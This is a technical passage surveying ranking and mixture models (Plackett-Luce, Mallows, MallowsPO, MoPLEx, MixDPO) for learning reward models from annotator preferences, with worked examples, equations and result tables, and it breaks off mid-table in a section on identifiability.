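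The property can make a reward model score the less popular kind of answer higher. In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, each prompt came with one concise answer from GPT-3.5 and three more informative answers from GPT-4, and the data recorded only the favourite. The fitted model scored the GPT-3.5 answers higher even though a large majority preferred GPT-4's. For example, if 70% of annotators want an informative answer and choose among the three at random, each gets about 23% of the votes, while the concise answer gets 30%. Xu and colleagues add that the flaw is not pronounced in ordinary training on pairs of answers.

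Complete rankings also help. If the same annotators ranked all four answers, with answers of the same kind in random order, the best Plackett-Luce fit would put the informative answers ahead. But it would predict that an informative answer beats the concise one 80% of the time, when the true share is 70%. The estimate is too high because the model treats three near-copies ranked above the concise answer as three separate pieces of evidence.

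### Mallows: distance from a central ranking

The statistician Colin Mallows proposed his model in 1957. It has two parameters: a central ranking $R_0$ and a dispersion parameter $\phi$ between 0 and 1. The probability of a ranking $R$ is

$$P(R) = \frac{\phi^{\,d(R,R_0)}}{Z(\phi)}, \qquad Z(\phi) = \sum_{R'} \phi^{\,d(R',R_0)}.$$

The distance $d$ is usually the Kendall distance, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. The rankings A, B, C and B, A, C disagree only about A and B, so their distance is 1. The rankings A, B, C and C, B, A disagree about all three pairs, so their distance is 3. *Minimizing Time-to-Rank* (Li, Sikdar and colleagues, 2019) interprets the Kendall distance physically, as the total number of positions that items move when someone sorts a list by dragging them upwards, one at a time, into their final order.

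Each extra disagreement with the central ranking multiplies a ranking's probability by $\phi$. As $\phi$ approaches 0, everyone gives the central ranking, and at $\phi = 1$ every ranking is equally likely. The normalising constant $Z(\phi)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The six rankings of three responses lie at distances 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 from the central one, so

$$Z(\phi) = 1 + 2\phi + 2\phi^2 + \phi^3 = (1+\phi)(1+\phi+\phi^2).$$

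With $\phi = 0.5$, the normalizing constant is 2.625. If the central ranking is A, B, C, the ranking B, A, C has probability $0.5/2.625$, or 19%.

The factors of $Z(\phi)$ correspond to successive choices. Putting A, B or C first creates 0, 1 or 2 disagreements with the central ranking, which gives the factor $1+\phi+\phi^2$. Ordering the remaining two creates 0 or 1, which gives $1+\phi$. The pattern continues for longer lists, so finding the constant for nine responses doesn't require summing over all 362,880 rankings. Not every distance has such a shortcut. Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model*, explain that most work has used the Kendall distance because it has one.

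Mallows derived the model by imagining someone who builds a ranking from pairwise comparisons. The person judges every pair separately, agrees with the central ranking on each with probability $1/(1+\phi)$, and starts again if the judgements contain a cycle. At $\phi = 0.5$, the person agrees with the central ranking on two thirds of pairs on average, counting the attempts that contain cycles.

### What each model can express

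With the parameters used above, the two models agree on four of the six rankings.

| Ranking | Kendall distance from A, B, C | Plackett-Luce, weights 4, 2, 1 | Mallows, $\phi = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The two models differ only when the annotator picks B first. In the Plackett-Luce model, A is then still four times as likely as C to come next. In the Mallows model, A is only twice as likely, because removing B makes A and C neighbours in the central ranking, and only their order matters.

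Plackett-Luce can therefore express how far apart responses are. Weights of 100, 1.1 and 1 describe a clear winner followed by two nearly tied responses. A Mallows model with the Kendall distance cannot describe this, because every pair of neighbours in the central ranking has the same vote share, $1/(1+\phi)$. The Mallows model's simplicity can be an advantage when the size of a gap is mostly noise. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) suggests that relying on order alone makes a Mallows model more robust to errors in the data.

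### Why Plackett-Luce suits neural networks

A neural reward model already produces the only thing that Plackett-Luce needs, a score for each response. For a ranking of $K$ responses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \Big[\log \sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)} - r(x,y_k)\Big].$$

The loss changes smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent works as it does for Bradley-Terry. The number of responses can vary from prompt to prompt, and the network can score a response that no annotator has seen. If annotators name only their top two, the developer keeps only the first two terms of the sum.

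*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a Plackett-Luce model to rankings of responses, scoring each response by a weighted sum of rubric features. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) takes the scores that reward models from a public benchmark give to four responses, and uses the same formula to turn them into the probability that each response is best. A developer with an ordinary reward model therefore already has a distribution over rankings, provided the Plackett-Luce assumptions hold.

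A Mallows model needs a central ranking, which is harder to learn. A small change in a network's parameters usually leaves the order unchanged and occasionally swaps two responses, so the loss is flat almost everywhere and its gradient doesn't show how to improve the parameters. Searching over orders directly is also slow. Vitelli and colleagues note that finding the ranking with the smallest total distance to the data is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every long list.

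For a short list, the central ranking of a Mallows model can be found by trying every order. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) fits the model to 15,000 rankings of five language models by checking all 120 possible central rankings and then searching for the best dispersion. All 1,000 random resamples of the data gave the same central ranking. This is a favourable case, since judges ranked the same five items thousands of times. A typical preference dataset has new responses for every prompt and perhaps one ranking of them. A Mallows model fitted to a single ranking would make that ranking the centre and set the dispersion to 0, which gives every other ranking zero probability.

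Incomplete rankings make a Mallows model even harder to use. Calculating the probability that someone prefers A to C requires adding up the probabilities of all complete rankings that put A above C. With the Kendall distance, there is a formula for pairs, but larger incomplete rankings usually require simulation. Vitelli and colleagues treat the missing positions as unknowns and repeatedly draw plausible values for them.

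### Fitting one component to two camps

In the earlier example of two camps, half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, so a Bradley-Terry model scores all three equally. The complete rankings also show that B is always second, which the pairwise votes behind those scores do not show.

A and C play symmetrical roles, so the best Plackett-Luce fit gives both a weight of 1 and leaves only B's weight $w$ to find. Each of the two real rankings then has probability

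$$\frac{1}{2+w}\cdot\frac{w}{1+w}.$$

Nobody picks B first, so the first choices become more probable as $w$ approaches 0, but everyone picks B second, so the second choices become more probable as $w$ grows. The product of the two probabilities is largest at $w = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$.

The two camps order every pair in opposite ways, so any central ranking in a Mallows model with the Kendall distance disagrees with the data on an average of 1.5 of the three pairs. Rankings drawn uniformly at random also disagree with it on an average of 1.5 pairs, so the best fit is $\phi = 1$, the uniform distribution.

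| | Annotators | Best Plackett-Luce fit | Best Mallows fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50% | 17% | 17% |
| C, B, A | 50% | 17% | 17% |
| B, A, C | 0% | 21% | 17% |
| B, C, A | 0% | 21% | 17% |
| A, C, B | 0% | 12% | 17% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 12% | 17% |
| B first, in total | 0% | 41% | 33% |

Plackett-Luce assigns the highest probabilities to two rankings that nobody holds. It also predicts that B beats A in 59% of votes, when the true share is 50%. Breaking the rankings into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, would have avoided that error. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) points out that this step discards the joint structure of a ranking, but here keeping that structure makes the predicted share less accurate because Plackett-Luce cannot represent it.

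The error would matter in training, because a policy would learn to produce B more often. This result depends on an arbitrary decision to build rankings from the top down, though some people might welcome it because B is everyone's second choice. Marden describes a version of the model in which people pick the worst item first, then the worst of the rest, and shows that the two versions agree only if all items are equally preferred. When fitted to the two camps, the worst-first version puts B last 41% of the time, and a policy trained on it would learn to avoid B.

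Other distances do not solve the problem for the Mallows model. Spearman's distance, which sums the squared changes in position, also gives the uniform distribution. The footrule, which sums the absolute changes, does slightly better by making one camp's ranking the centre. It gives that ranking a probability of 32% and the other camp's 11%, but the choice of camp is arbitrary.

The property "complete consensus", described in Marden's notes, explains why both models fail. A distribution has this property if the items can be put in one overall order such that, for any two items, most people prefer the higher one wherever the other items are placed. Plackett-Luce models with unequal weights have it, and so do Mallows models with the Kendall distance and $\phi$ below 1. The two camps violate it because everyone who puts C last prefers A to B, while everyone who puts C first prefers B to A. No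 Plackett-Luce weights, and no Mallows central ranking and dispersion, can make A, B, C more likely than B, A, C and also make C, B, A more likely than C, A, B.

This also happens when the camps are unequal. Marden considers a population split 55/45 between the same two rankings. The best Mallows fit gives those rankings probabilities of 21% and 13%, and the rest goes to rankings that nobody holds. A single component of either kind suits a population whose members mostly agree and sometimes make mistakes, so a developer needs at least two components to describe two camps.

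Thies and colleagues tested both models on two real datasets, one of film rankings and one of political rankings. The predicted probabilities were generally a poor match for how often people gave each partial ranking of two or three items. Groups with opposed preferences are one possible cause, but the result doesn't show that the datasets contained such groups.

### MallowsPO

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) adapted the Mallows model to language models in *MallowsPO*, arguing that people agree more about some prompts than others. Nearly everyone will accept the same answer to "What is the capital of Kentucky?", but not to "How do you get over a fear?" Their method therefore gives each prompt $x$ its own dispersion $\phi(x)$ and its own central ranking of the possible responses.

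They avoid having to find the central ranking by borrowing a step from DPO. Let $k(y)$ be the position of response $y$ in the central ranking, with 1 for the best, and treat $-k(y)$ as the reward. DPO's identity then gives

$$k(y_l) - k(y_w) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that the language model can compute. Call it $\Delta$. In the version based on Spearman's distance, the chance of preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ when someone judges the pair alone is a logistic function of the difference in positions, so the loss becomes

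$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(c(x)\,\Delta\big), \qquad c(x) = -2\log\phi(x).$$

This is the DPO loss with an extra factor that depends on the prompt. Setting $c(x) = 1$ for every prompt gives DPO. When $\phi(x)$ is close to 1, the factor is close to 0 and the pair has little influence on training.

A second version uses the Kendall distance. It replaces the logistic function with the chance that a Mallows ranking puts $y_w$ above $y_l$, which for positive $\Delta$ is

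$$g(\Delta) = \frac{\Delta+1}{1-\phi^{\Delta+1}} - \frac{\Delta}{1-\phi^{\Delta}}.$$

With $\phi = 0.5$, this gives 67% for adjacent responses in the central ranking and 76% for those two places apart, as in the example above.

In both versions, the step that avoids the search also relaxes the model. Positions are whole numbers, but $\Delta$ can take any value, and the loss does not force the responses to be evenly spaced. As before, the policy learns a score for each response.

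### How MallowsPO estimates dispersion

Estimating $\phi(x)$ from people would require several annotators per prompt. Chen and colleagues use the language model's own uncertainty instead. They measure the entropy of its predictions for each next token (a word or part of a word) in the chosen and rejected responses. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain what comes next and highest when every token is equally likely. If $H$ is the entropy as a fraction of its maximum, the estimate is

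$$-\log \phi(x) \approx -\phi^{*} \log H,$$

where the constant $\phi^{*}$ makes the average over the dataset equal to 1. The estimate therefore shows only whether a prompt is more or less dispersed than the average one.

The estimate tracked the true dispersion on rankings generated from a known Mallows model. The prompts at the extremes also look plausible, with factual questions at one end and advice at the other. But entropy over tokens measures how many ways a text might continue, not how much people disagree. It could be high when an answer that everyone would accept can be worded in many ways, and low when a question divides people. A direct test would compare the estimate with the votes of several annotators on the same prompts.

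The estimates varied little on some data. For the task of continuing film reviews, almost all lay between 0.8 and 1.2. Using such values as the factor $c(x)$ changes a predicted vote share of 73% to between 69% and 77%.

The factor $c(x)$ also has two opposing effects on prompts with high dispersion. It makes the early training steps smaller. But Chen and colleagues prove that their method is equivalent to DPO with a weaker penalty on such prompts, so training that runs to the end moves the policy further from its starting point. Suppose annotators split 60/40 on a pair. DPO predicts this split at $\Delta = 0.41$, while their method needs $\Delta = 0.81$ on a prompt with $c(x) = 0.5$. A policy that fitted the vote shares exactly would therefore favour the majority's response more strongly on the prompts with the highest dispersion. In practice, the first effect probably matters more because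 training is brief.

### Results and what they measure

Chen and colleagues first compared the methods on five options with random rewards and only 16 comparisons. DPO tended to put almost all its probability on one option, while the Kendall version of MallowsPO kept some probability on other promising options. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. With GPT-4 as judge, MallowsPO's responses beat DPO's in 51% to 58% of comparisons on prompts from the same dataset, and in 53% to 61% on prompts from two other datasets.

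With the larger Llama-3-8B, win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark were higher when the dispersion factor was added to DPO and two of its variants. After adjustment for the judge's preference for long answers, the win rate rose from 42.6% to 43.1% for DPO, from 43.4% to 44.7% for IPO and from 50.0% to 51.9% for SimPO. The reported standard deviations were about 0.8 points, so the gain for DPO in that comparison is small, although MallowsPO also had the higher average over ten repeated runs.

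In the Llama experiment, one reward model chose the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. There was no disagreement between annotators, so the method's gains over DPO must come from something else, perhaps from giving more weight to prompts on which the language model is confident. Chen and colleagues leave open why their method outperforms DPO and how the dispersion factor contributes.

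Tang and Feng extended the approach from pairs to longer rankings. They used a distance called the reverse major index, under which the chance of choosing a response from any set falls by a factor of $\phi$ for each response in the set that the central ranking places higher. The loss counts how often the policy's order contradicts the annotator's choice. Because this count changes in steps, they replaced the steps with smooth curves. They took the dispersion estimate from MallowsPO. Their training data gave the best two of five responses in order. The table shows win rates for Llama-3-8B.

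| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair per prompt | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% |
| Plackett-Luce, top two | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% |
| Mallows, top two | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% |

Both ranking models did better than DPO trained on all the pairs that the same rankings imply, which is good evidence for training on whole rankings instead of splitting them into pairs. The evidence for Mallows over ordinary DPO is weaker. The Mallows version's gain on AlpacaEval 2 falls from nearly 13 points to less than one after adjusting for length, so longer answers may account for most of it, though this version also led on Arena-Hard. Here too, a single reward model supplied all the preferences.

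These methods let the amount of disagreement vary between prompts, but they still assume one central order for each prompt. When annotators split into two opposed groups, the best fit is a dispersion close to 1, so the prompt has almost no influence on training, as if every annotator had been indifferent.

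## Mixtures of rankings and how they are fitted

When annotators fall into two opposed camps, a single Plackett-Luce or Mallows model spreads probability over rankings that nobody holds. A mixture gives each camp a model of its own. It has $k$ ranking models, the components, and a weight $\alpha_c$ for each one, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of a ranking $R$ is then

$$P(R) = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \alpha_c\, P_c(R),$$

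as if each annotator first drew a component at random and then drew a ranking from it.

Two components are enough to model the camps that rank three responses A, B, C and C, B, A. One component gives A, B and C Plackett-Luce weights of 10,000, 100 and 1, the other reverses these weights, and the mixture weights the two components equally. Each component produces its own camp's ranking 98% of the time, so the mixture gives each camp's ranking a probability of 49%. It puts B first 1% of the time, compared with 41% for the best single Plackett-Luce model.

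To fit a mixture to rankings $R_1, \dots, R_n$, a developer looks for the weights and component parameters that maximise the log-likelihood

$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{c=1}^{k} \alpha_c\, P_c(R_i).$$

The dataset doesn't record which component each ranking came from, so the developer can't sort the rankings into $k$ groups and fit one model to each. The developer has to fit the components together because of the sum inside the logarithm.

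### Expectation-maximization by hand

The usual method is expectation-maximization, which the statisticians Dempster, Laird and Rubin described in 1977. It starts from rough guesses for the components and alternates between two steps. The expectation step calculates the probability that ranking $i$ came from component $c$, given the current parameters:

$$\gamma_{i,c} = \frac{\alpha_c\, P_c(R_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, P_j(R_i)}.$$

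The maximization step sets each weight $\alpha_c$ to the average of $\gamma_{i,c}$ over all rankings. It then refits each component $c$ to the whole dataset, weighting ranking $i$ by $\gamma_{i,c}$.

Suppose ten annotators rank three responses. Five give A, B, C; one gives A, C, B; and four give C, B, A. The mixture has two Mallows components with the Kendall distance, equal weights and a dispersion of $\phi = 0.5$. Component 1 starts with the central ranking A, B, C, and component 2 starts with C, A, B, which no annotator gave.

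Since the weights and dispersions are equal, the expectation step depends only on the distances. The ranking A, B, C is at distance 0 from component 1's centre and 2 from the other, so component 1 gets a share of $1/(1+0.5^2) = 80\%$.

| Ranking | Annotators | Distance to A, B, C | Distance to C, A, B | Share for component 1 | Share for component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 0 | 2 | 80% | 20% |
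| A, C, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| C, B, A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 20% | 80% |

Component 1 receives $5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 + 4 \times 0.2 = 5.3$ rankings' worth of data and component 2 receives 4.7, so the new weights are 0.53 and 0.47. Component 2's data consist of 1.0 of A, B, C; 0.5 of A, C, B; and 3.2 of C, B, A. C beats B by 3.7 to 1.0, and both C and B beat A by 3.2 to 1.5, so component 2's central ranking moves to C, B, A. Component 1 keeps its centre. The average distance from the centre is now 0.55 in component 1 and 0.85 in component 2, which correspond to dispersions of 0.28 and 0.46.

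After this one round, the ten rankings are about 23 times as probable under the mixture as they were at the start. Repeating the expectation step gives component 1 a 94% share of A, B, C; a 68% share of A, C, B; and a 3% share of C, B, A. Further rounds separate the two groups further until component 2 holds only the four C, B, A rankings. The annotator who gave A, C, B ends up in component 1 as an imprecise member of the larger group, though that person may have a third point of view.

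### Poor solutions and the choice of k

Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the result depends on the starting point. If both components in the example had started with the same centre and dispersion, each would have received half of every ranking. Both refits would then have used the same data, and the components would have stayed identical, with a dispersion of about 0.80, which gives even the central ranking a probability of 23%. Even when the components start out different, the method can stop at a peak that isn't the highest, because a mixture's likelihood can have many separate peaks. *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Nguyen and Zhang, 2023) points out that there is no guarantee of how close the method's stopping point is to the best one.

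Researchers commonly run the method from several random starts and keep the most probable result. Nguyen and Zhang instead turn each ranking into a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each pair of items, and group similar lists. They convert the vote shares within each group into starting scores. In their simulations, these scores were better starting estimates than random ones.

They also sped up the maximization step, which is slow for Plackett-Luce components because the best scores have no simple formula. For rankings of 14 candidates in an election in Meath, Ireland, their method took about 25 minutes. An older method that solves the same step exactly took 19 hours and fitted new rankings about equally well.

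The number of components needs a separate rule, because the best achievable likelihood never falls when $k$ increases. Nguyen and Zhang use the Bayesian information criterion, which picks the $k$ with the lowest value of

$$\mathrm{BIC} = p \log n - 2\ell,$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters. For rankings of ten items, one more Plackett-Luce component adds nine free scores and a weight. With 5,000 rankings, the log-likelihood has to rise by more than 43 to justify those ten parameters. *Bayesian mixture of Plackett-Luce models for partially ranked data* (2015) compares alternative criteria for the case where people rank only some of the items.

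Such a rule is hard to apply to a language model, where each component may have millions of parameters that don't act independently. For these models, researchers usually either choose $k$ by testing several values on held-out data or set it to the number of groups they know the data contain.

### From elections to robots

Statisticians developed these mixtures for data such as ballots. Gormley and Murphy, for example, used them in 2008 to look for voting blocs in the Irish electorate. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, brought the idea to reward learning. In one of their tasks, a robot has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The fruit shelf is full, the shelf usually used for cooked meals has some space, and the toy shelf has plenty. People disagree about the best choice, so a single reward fitted to everyone's rankings may suit none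 of them.

Myers and colleagues modelled each point of view as a reward function, a weighted sum of known features such as the shelf and the robot's speed. People ranked six video clips at a time, and a mixture of Plackett-Luce models linked the rankings to the reward functions. The researchers did not group the rankings by person, because one person can have several reward functions. For example, a usually timid driver may drive aggressively when in a hurry.

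One study fitted its mixture without expectation-maximization, which was feasible because there were only about a dozen features. It drew many sets of parameters that were plausible given the rankings so far, and used these to choose the six clips whose ranking would be most informative. In simulations with two true rewards, the error of a two-component model fell over 15 rankings, while the error of a single-reward model did not.

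In a user study with a simulated moon lander, 24 people ranked clips according to one of two instructions, to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. The algorithm did not know which instruction applied to each ranking. Choosing informative clips reduced the number of rankings needed by about 35% compared with choosing clips at random. For the banana task, 26 people worked in pairs and followed their own preferences, and choosing informative clips reduced the number by about 10%.

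The method needs the number of components in advance, but a wrong number may do little harm if it is large enough. On simulated data with five true rewards, models with five and seven components did best, and only the one-component model was significantly worse.

### MiCRo: choosing components by context

Most preference datasets for language models contain pairs, so early mixtures for text used Bradley-Terry components. In *MiCRo*, as in the later PRISM reward model, a router sets the weights. It gives component $c$ a weight $f_c(x)$ that depends on the prompt $x$, so the predicted vote share is

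$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sum_{c=1}^{k} f_c(x)\, \sigma\big(r_c(x,y_w) - r_c(x,y_l)\big).$$

The components are linear scoring functions on top of a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model. Gradient descent trains them and the router together to maximize the likelihood. An extra term in the loss penalizes giving all the weight to one component.

A prompt alone often doesn't show what a user wants, so a second training stage adds context, such as a sentence stating the criterion the user cares about. This stage leaves the components unchanged and uses about 50 labelled comparisons per criterion. For each one, it raises the weights of the components that predicted the choice well:

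$$f_c \;\to\; \frac{f_c\, p_c^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j f_j\, p_j^{1/\tau}},$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that component $c$ gave to the recorded choice and $\tau$ controls the size of the change. With $\tau = 1$, this is the formula of the expectation step. If two components start with equal weights and gave the choice probabilities of 80% and 20%, their new weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The router then learns to predict the new weights from the prompt and context, so it can serve a new user without any comparisons from that user.

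MiCRo's 16-point advantage over a single score on the RPR dataset was measured with models trained on RPR's own opposed preferences. The gap on RPR was much smaller when the models were trained on other data. MiCRo scored 81.3% compared with 77.5% for the single score when both were trained on HelpSteer2, and 81.1% compared with 80.0% when both were trained on a collection of about 700,000 comparisons. The context in these tests also included the criterion explicitly. Real users usually leave such things implicit, and few public datasets contain rich information about them.

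### MoPLEx: a mixture over whole rankings

In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted mixtures of Plackett-Luce models to whole rankings of text. Each component is an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a shared language model. The component's score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the implicit reward from DPO, $\beta \log \frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, where $\pi_c$ is the language model with adapter $c$. Their main experiments used a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Four adapters increase that number by 13.5%, and twelve increase it by 40.5%.

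Short rankings may not contain enough information to determine the components, so the algorithm first lengthens them. The base language model generates extra responses to each prompt, and the algorithm places them all below the ranked ones, in no particular order. If $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the originally ranked responses from best to worst, component $c$ gives the lengthened ranking the probability

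$$P_c = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \frac{e^{r_c(x,y_t)}}{\sum_{l=t}^{m} e^{r_c(x,y_l)} + G_c},$$

where $G_c$ is the sum of $e^{r_c(x,y)}$ over the generated responses. This is a Plackett-Luce ranking that stops after $m$ choices.

Nobody judged the generated responses, so their position in the ranking is an assumption and adds no information about anyone's preferences. Li and colleagues checked this assumption with ranking models trained on the original data. More than 81% of the generated responses scored below the existing ones, and none reached the top two places.

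Lengthening the rankings makes training expensive. With 12 components and 26 responses, one ranking requires 312 scores, each of which takes a pass through the language model. The algorithm therefore computes exact scores for only a few responses, the anchors, and estimates the rest. Let $h(y)$ be the list of numbers that represents response $y$ at the network's input. For an anchor $y_0$, the estimate is

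$$r_c(x,y) \approx r_c(x,y_0) + \nabla_h r_c(x,y_0) \cdot \big(h(y) - h(y_0)\big),$$

a straight-line extrapolation from the anchor. The algorithm averages the estimates from all the anchors. With six anchors, the same ranking needs 72 exact scores.

The reported error of these estimates on UltraFeedback is below 5% for models of up to 34 billion parameters, but this is the average of the squared relative error. Estimates were typically off by about 22% of the score for the responses furthest from the anchor, where the reported error is 4.8%, and by about 3% for the closest responses.

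Expectation-maximization then proceeds as in the example with ten annotators. The expectation step uses the estimated scores to calculate each component's share of each ranking. The maximization step updates the weights and trains every adapter by gradient descent on all the rankings, weighted by those shares.

### Who ranked the responses

The experiments used two datasets in which GPT-4 supplied the preferences. The first is *UltraFeedback*, for which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected about 64,000 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. A reward model trained only on these scores agreed with human choices in 66.8% of cases on average across four other datasets, so the scores reflect something people value.

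Li and colleagues turned one judge's scores on each of four criteria into a ranking and treated the four criteria as four groups. They kept only a subset in which the criteria gave different rankings, including 3,612 rankings for training, so the data cannot show how often the criteria conflict.

The second dataset comes from *PERSONA*, in which Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) created 1,586 fictional people from US census records, personality statistics and details invented by GPT-4. For each pair of responses, GPT-4 answered a question without seeing the persona, then rewrote its answer to reflect the persona's values. The dataset records the rewritten answer as the one the persona prefers. When GPT-4 played the persona and compared the two answers, it chose the rewritten one 96% of the time.

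Castricato and colleagues also asked 80 people to imitate 20 of the personas. GPT-4's choices agreed substantially with theirs, with a Cohen's kappa mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. This shows that GPT-4 and people imitate a described character in similar ways, but not that people who fit the description would make those choices.

Li and colleagues used 12 personas that differed in age, sex and race. GPT-4 wrote each persona's values into the winning response, so an algorithm can partly recognise the persona from the text. Ordinary annotation data lacks this clue because annotators choose between responses that weren't written for them.

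### How well MoPLEx recovered the groups

Clustering accuracy is the share of test rankings that the mixture assigns to the right group, after matching components to groups to maximise this share. Random assignment would score about 25% with four groups and 8% with twelve. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order. Besides DPO, the table includes LiPO, which trains one model on whole rankings, and three mixtures of Bradley-Terry models: MiCRo, MaxMin-RLHF and EM-DPO.

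| Method | Clustering, UltraFeedback | Clustering, Persona | Ranking, UltraFeedback | Ranking, Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one model | – | – | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| LiPO, one model | – | – | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| MiCRo | 26.6% | 19.6% | 57.7% | 53.2% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 27.2% | 18.4% | 60.6% | 49.8% |
| EM-DPO | 26.9% | 18.3% | 59.3% | 49.6% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% | 75.0% | 76.4% |

The mixtures of Bradley-Terry models barely beat chance at finding the UltraFeedback criteria, while MoPLEx assigned most rankings correctly. Li and colleagues report this gap as a "43.7%" improvement in clustering, but the figure is in percentage points. They ran every method on the same small language model, whereas MiCRo was originally built on a larger model already trained to judge responses, so the comparison may understate MiCRo's performance.

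To see which parts of the algorithm mattered, Li and colleagues changed one part at a time and measured ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback.

| Version | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete algorithm | 75.0% |
| Exact scores instead of estimates | 75.6% |
| Rankings split into pairs, with Bradley-Terry components | 71.6% |
| No generated responses | 70.7% |
| One component | 65.5% |

Using several components made the largest difference, 9.5 points. The one-component version still beat DPO by more than 7 points, so the mixture accounts for only part of the overall gain. On truthfulness, MoPLEx scored 70.5%, below DPO at 72.2% and LiPO at 74.5%.

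The measure of ranking accuracy may also favour mixtures. For each test ranking, the researchers used the fitted mixture to infer a component, then used that component to predict the order. The formula for inferring the component uses the ranking itself. If the researchers applied it unchanged, they selected the component using the same order it was meant to predict, an advantage that a single model can't have. However, the Bradley-Terry mixtures would have had the same advantage, and they did much worse.

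On Persona, accuracy rose from 59.6% with 12 responses per ranking to 76.4% with 26, then levelled off. Increasing the number of components from 4 to 12 raised accuracy from 65.2% to 76.4%, and using 16 added almost nothing, which is consistent with the 12 true groups. Using two anchors cut memory use to a third, but accuracy was only 63.8%, compared with 76.4% with six. With six anchors, the algorithm handled rankings of 32 responses using about half the memory that exact scores needed for 20.

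The experiments show that expectation-maximization can recover groups from rankings of text when the groups exist and their number is known. A developer who already knows the criteria, as with UltraFeedback, could instead train one reward model per criterion. Mixtures would be most useful for unlabelled groups of real annotators, which these datasets do not contain.

### MixDPO: varying the strength of preferences

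People can also agree on which response is better but differ in how reliably they choose it. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, modelled this kind of variation. Ordinary DPO multiplies the difference in implicit reward by a constant $\beta$, which sets how decisive annotators are. MixDPO draws $\beta$ from a distribution that it learns during training, so the predicted vote share is

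$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios. Economists call this a mixed logit model and have long used it to study choices such as how people travel to work.

Suppose half of the annotators have $\beta = 5$ and the other half have $\beta = 0.2$. When $\Delta = 1$, the first half choose the better response 99% of the time and the second half 55%, so the better response gets 77% of the votes. Doubling $\Delta$ raises this share only to 80%, because the first half already choose the better response almost every time and the second half still choose nearly at random. Ordinary DPO with a constant $\beta$ that matched the 77% at $\Delta = 1$ would predict 92% at $\Delta = 2$.

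This is a mixture with infinitely many components, but all of them rank the responses in the same order. Since $\beta$ is always positive, every annotator is more likely than not to choose the response with the higher reward. Imai and colleagues describe this mixture as a model of how strongly people respond to a shared notion of quality, not of disagreement about what quality is.

They tested a log-normal and a gamma distribution for $\beta$, using GPT-4-Turbo to judge each trained model's responses against those of the model it started from. On the PRISM chatbot conversations, a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 51.1% with DPO to 59.6% with the log-normal version and 62.3% with the gamma version. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the log-normal version did slightly better than DPO, but the gamma version lowered the win rate from 69.3% to 58.2%, and from 71.6%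 to 54.9% with a second model. The choice of distribution can therefore matter more than letting $\beta$ vary.

Imai and colleagues also propose using the learned variance of $\beta$ to measure how much preferences vary within a dataset. This variance was generally lower on Anthropic's data than on PRISM and a third dataset, which both have more diverse annotators and cover more contested topics. But the measure can miss opposed camps. If 60% of annotators always choose one response and 40% always choose the other, MixDPO can match this split with a small reward difference and no variation in $\beta$.

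## When the groups behind the data cannot be recovered

A mixture can fit the data perfectly and still describe groups that do not exist. This happens when two different mixtures give every possible observation the same probability, so no amount of data can distinguish them. A model is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its parameters uniquely, ignoring how the components are labelled. Whether a mixture is identifiable therefore depends on whether the data are votes on pairs, choices from three responses or complete rankings.

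### Balanced opposites

If half of a population holds one ranking and the other half holds its reverse, preferences on every pair split 50/50. Mao and Wu (2020), in *Learning Mixtures of Permutations*, credit this observation to Awasthi and colleagues. For example, with three responses, a population split evenly between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A gives the same pairwise splits as one split evenly between B, A, C and C, A, B.

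| | A, B, C and C, B, A | B, A, C and C, A, B |
|---|---|---|
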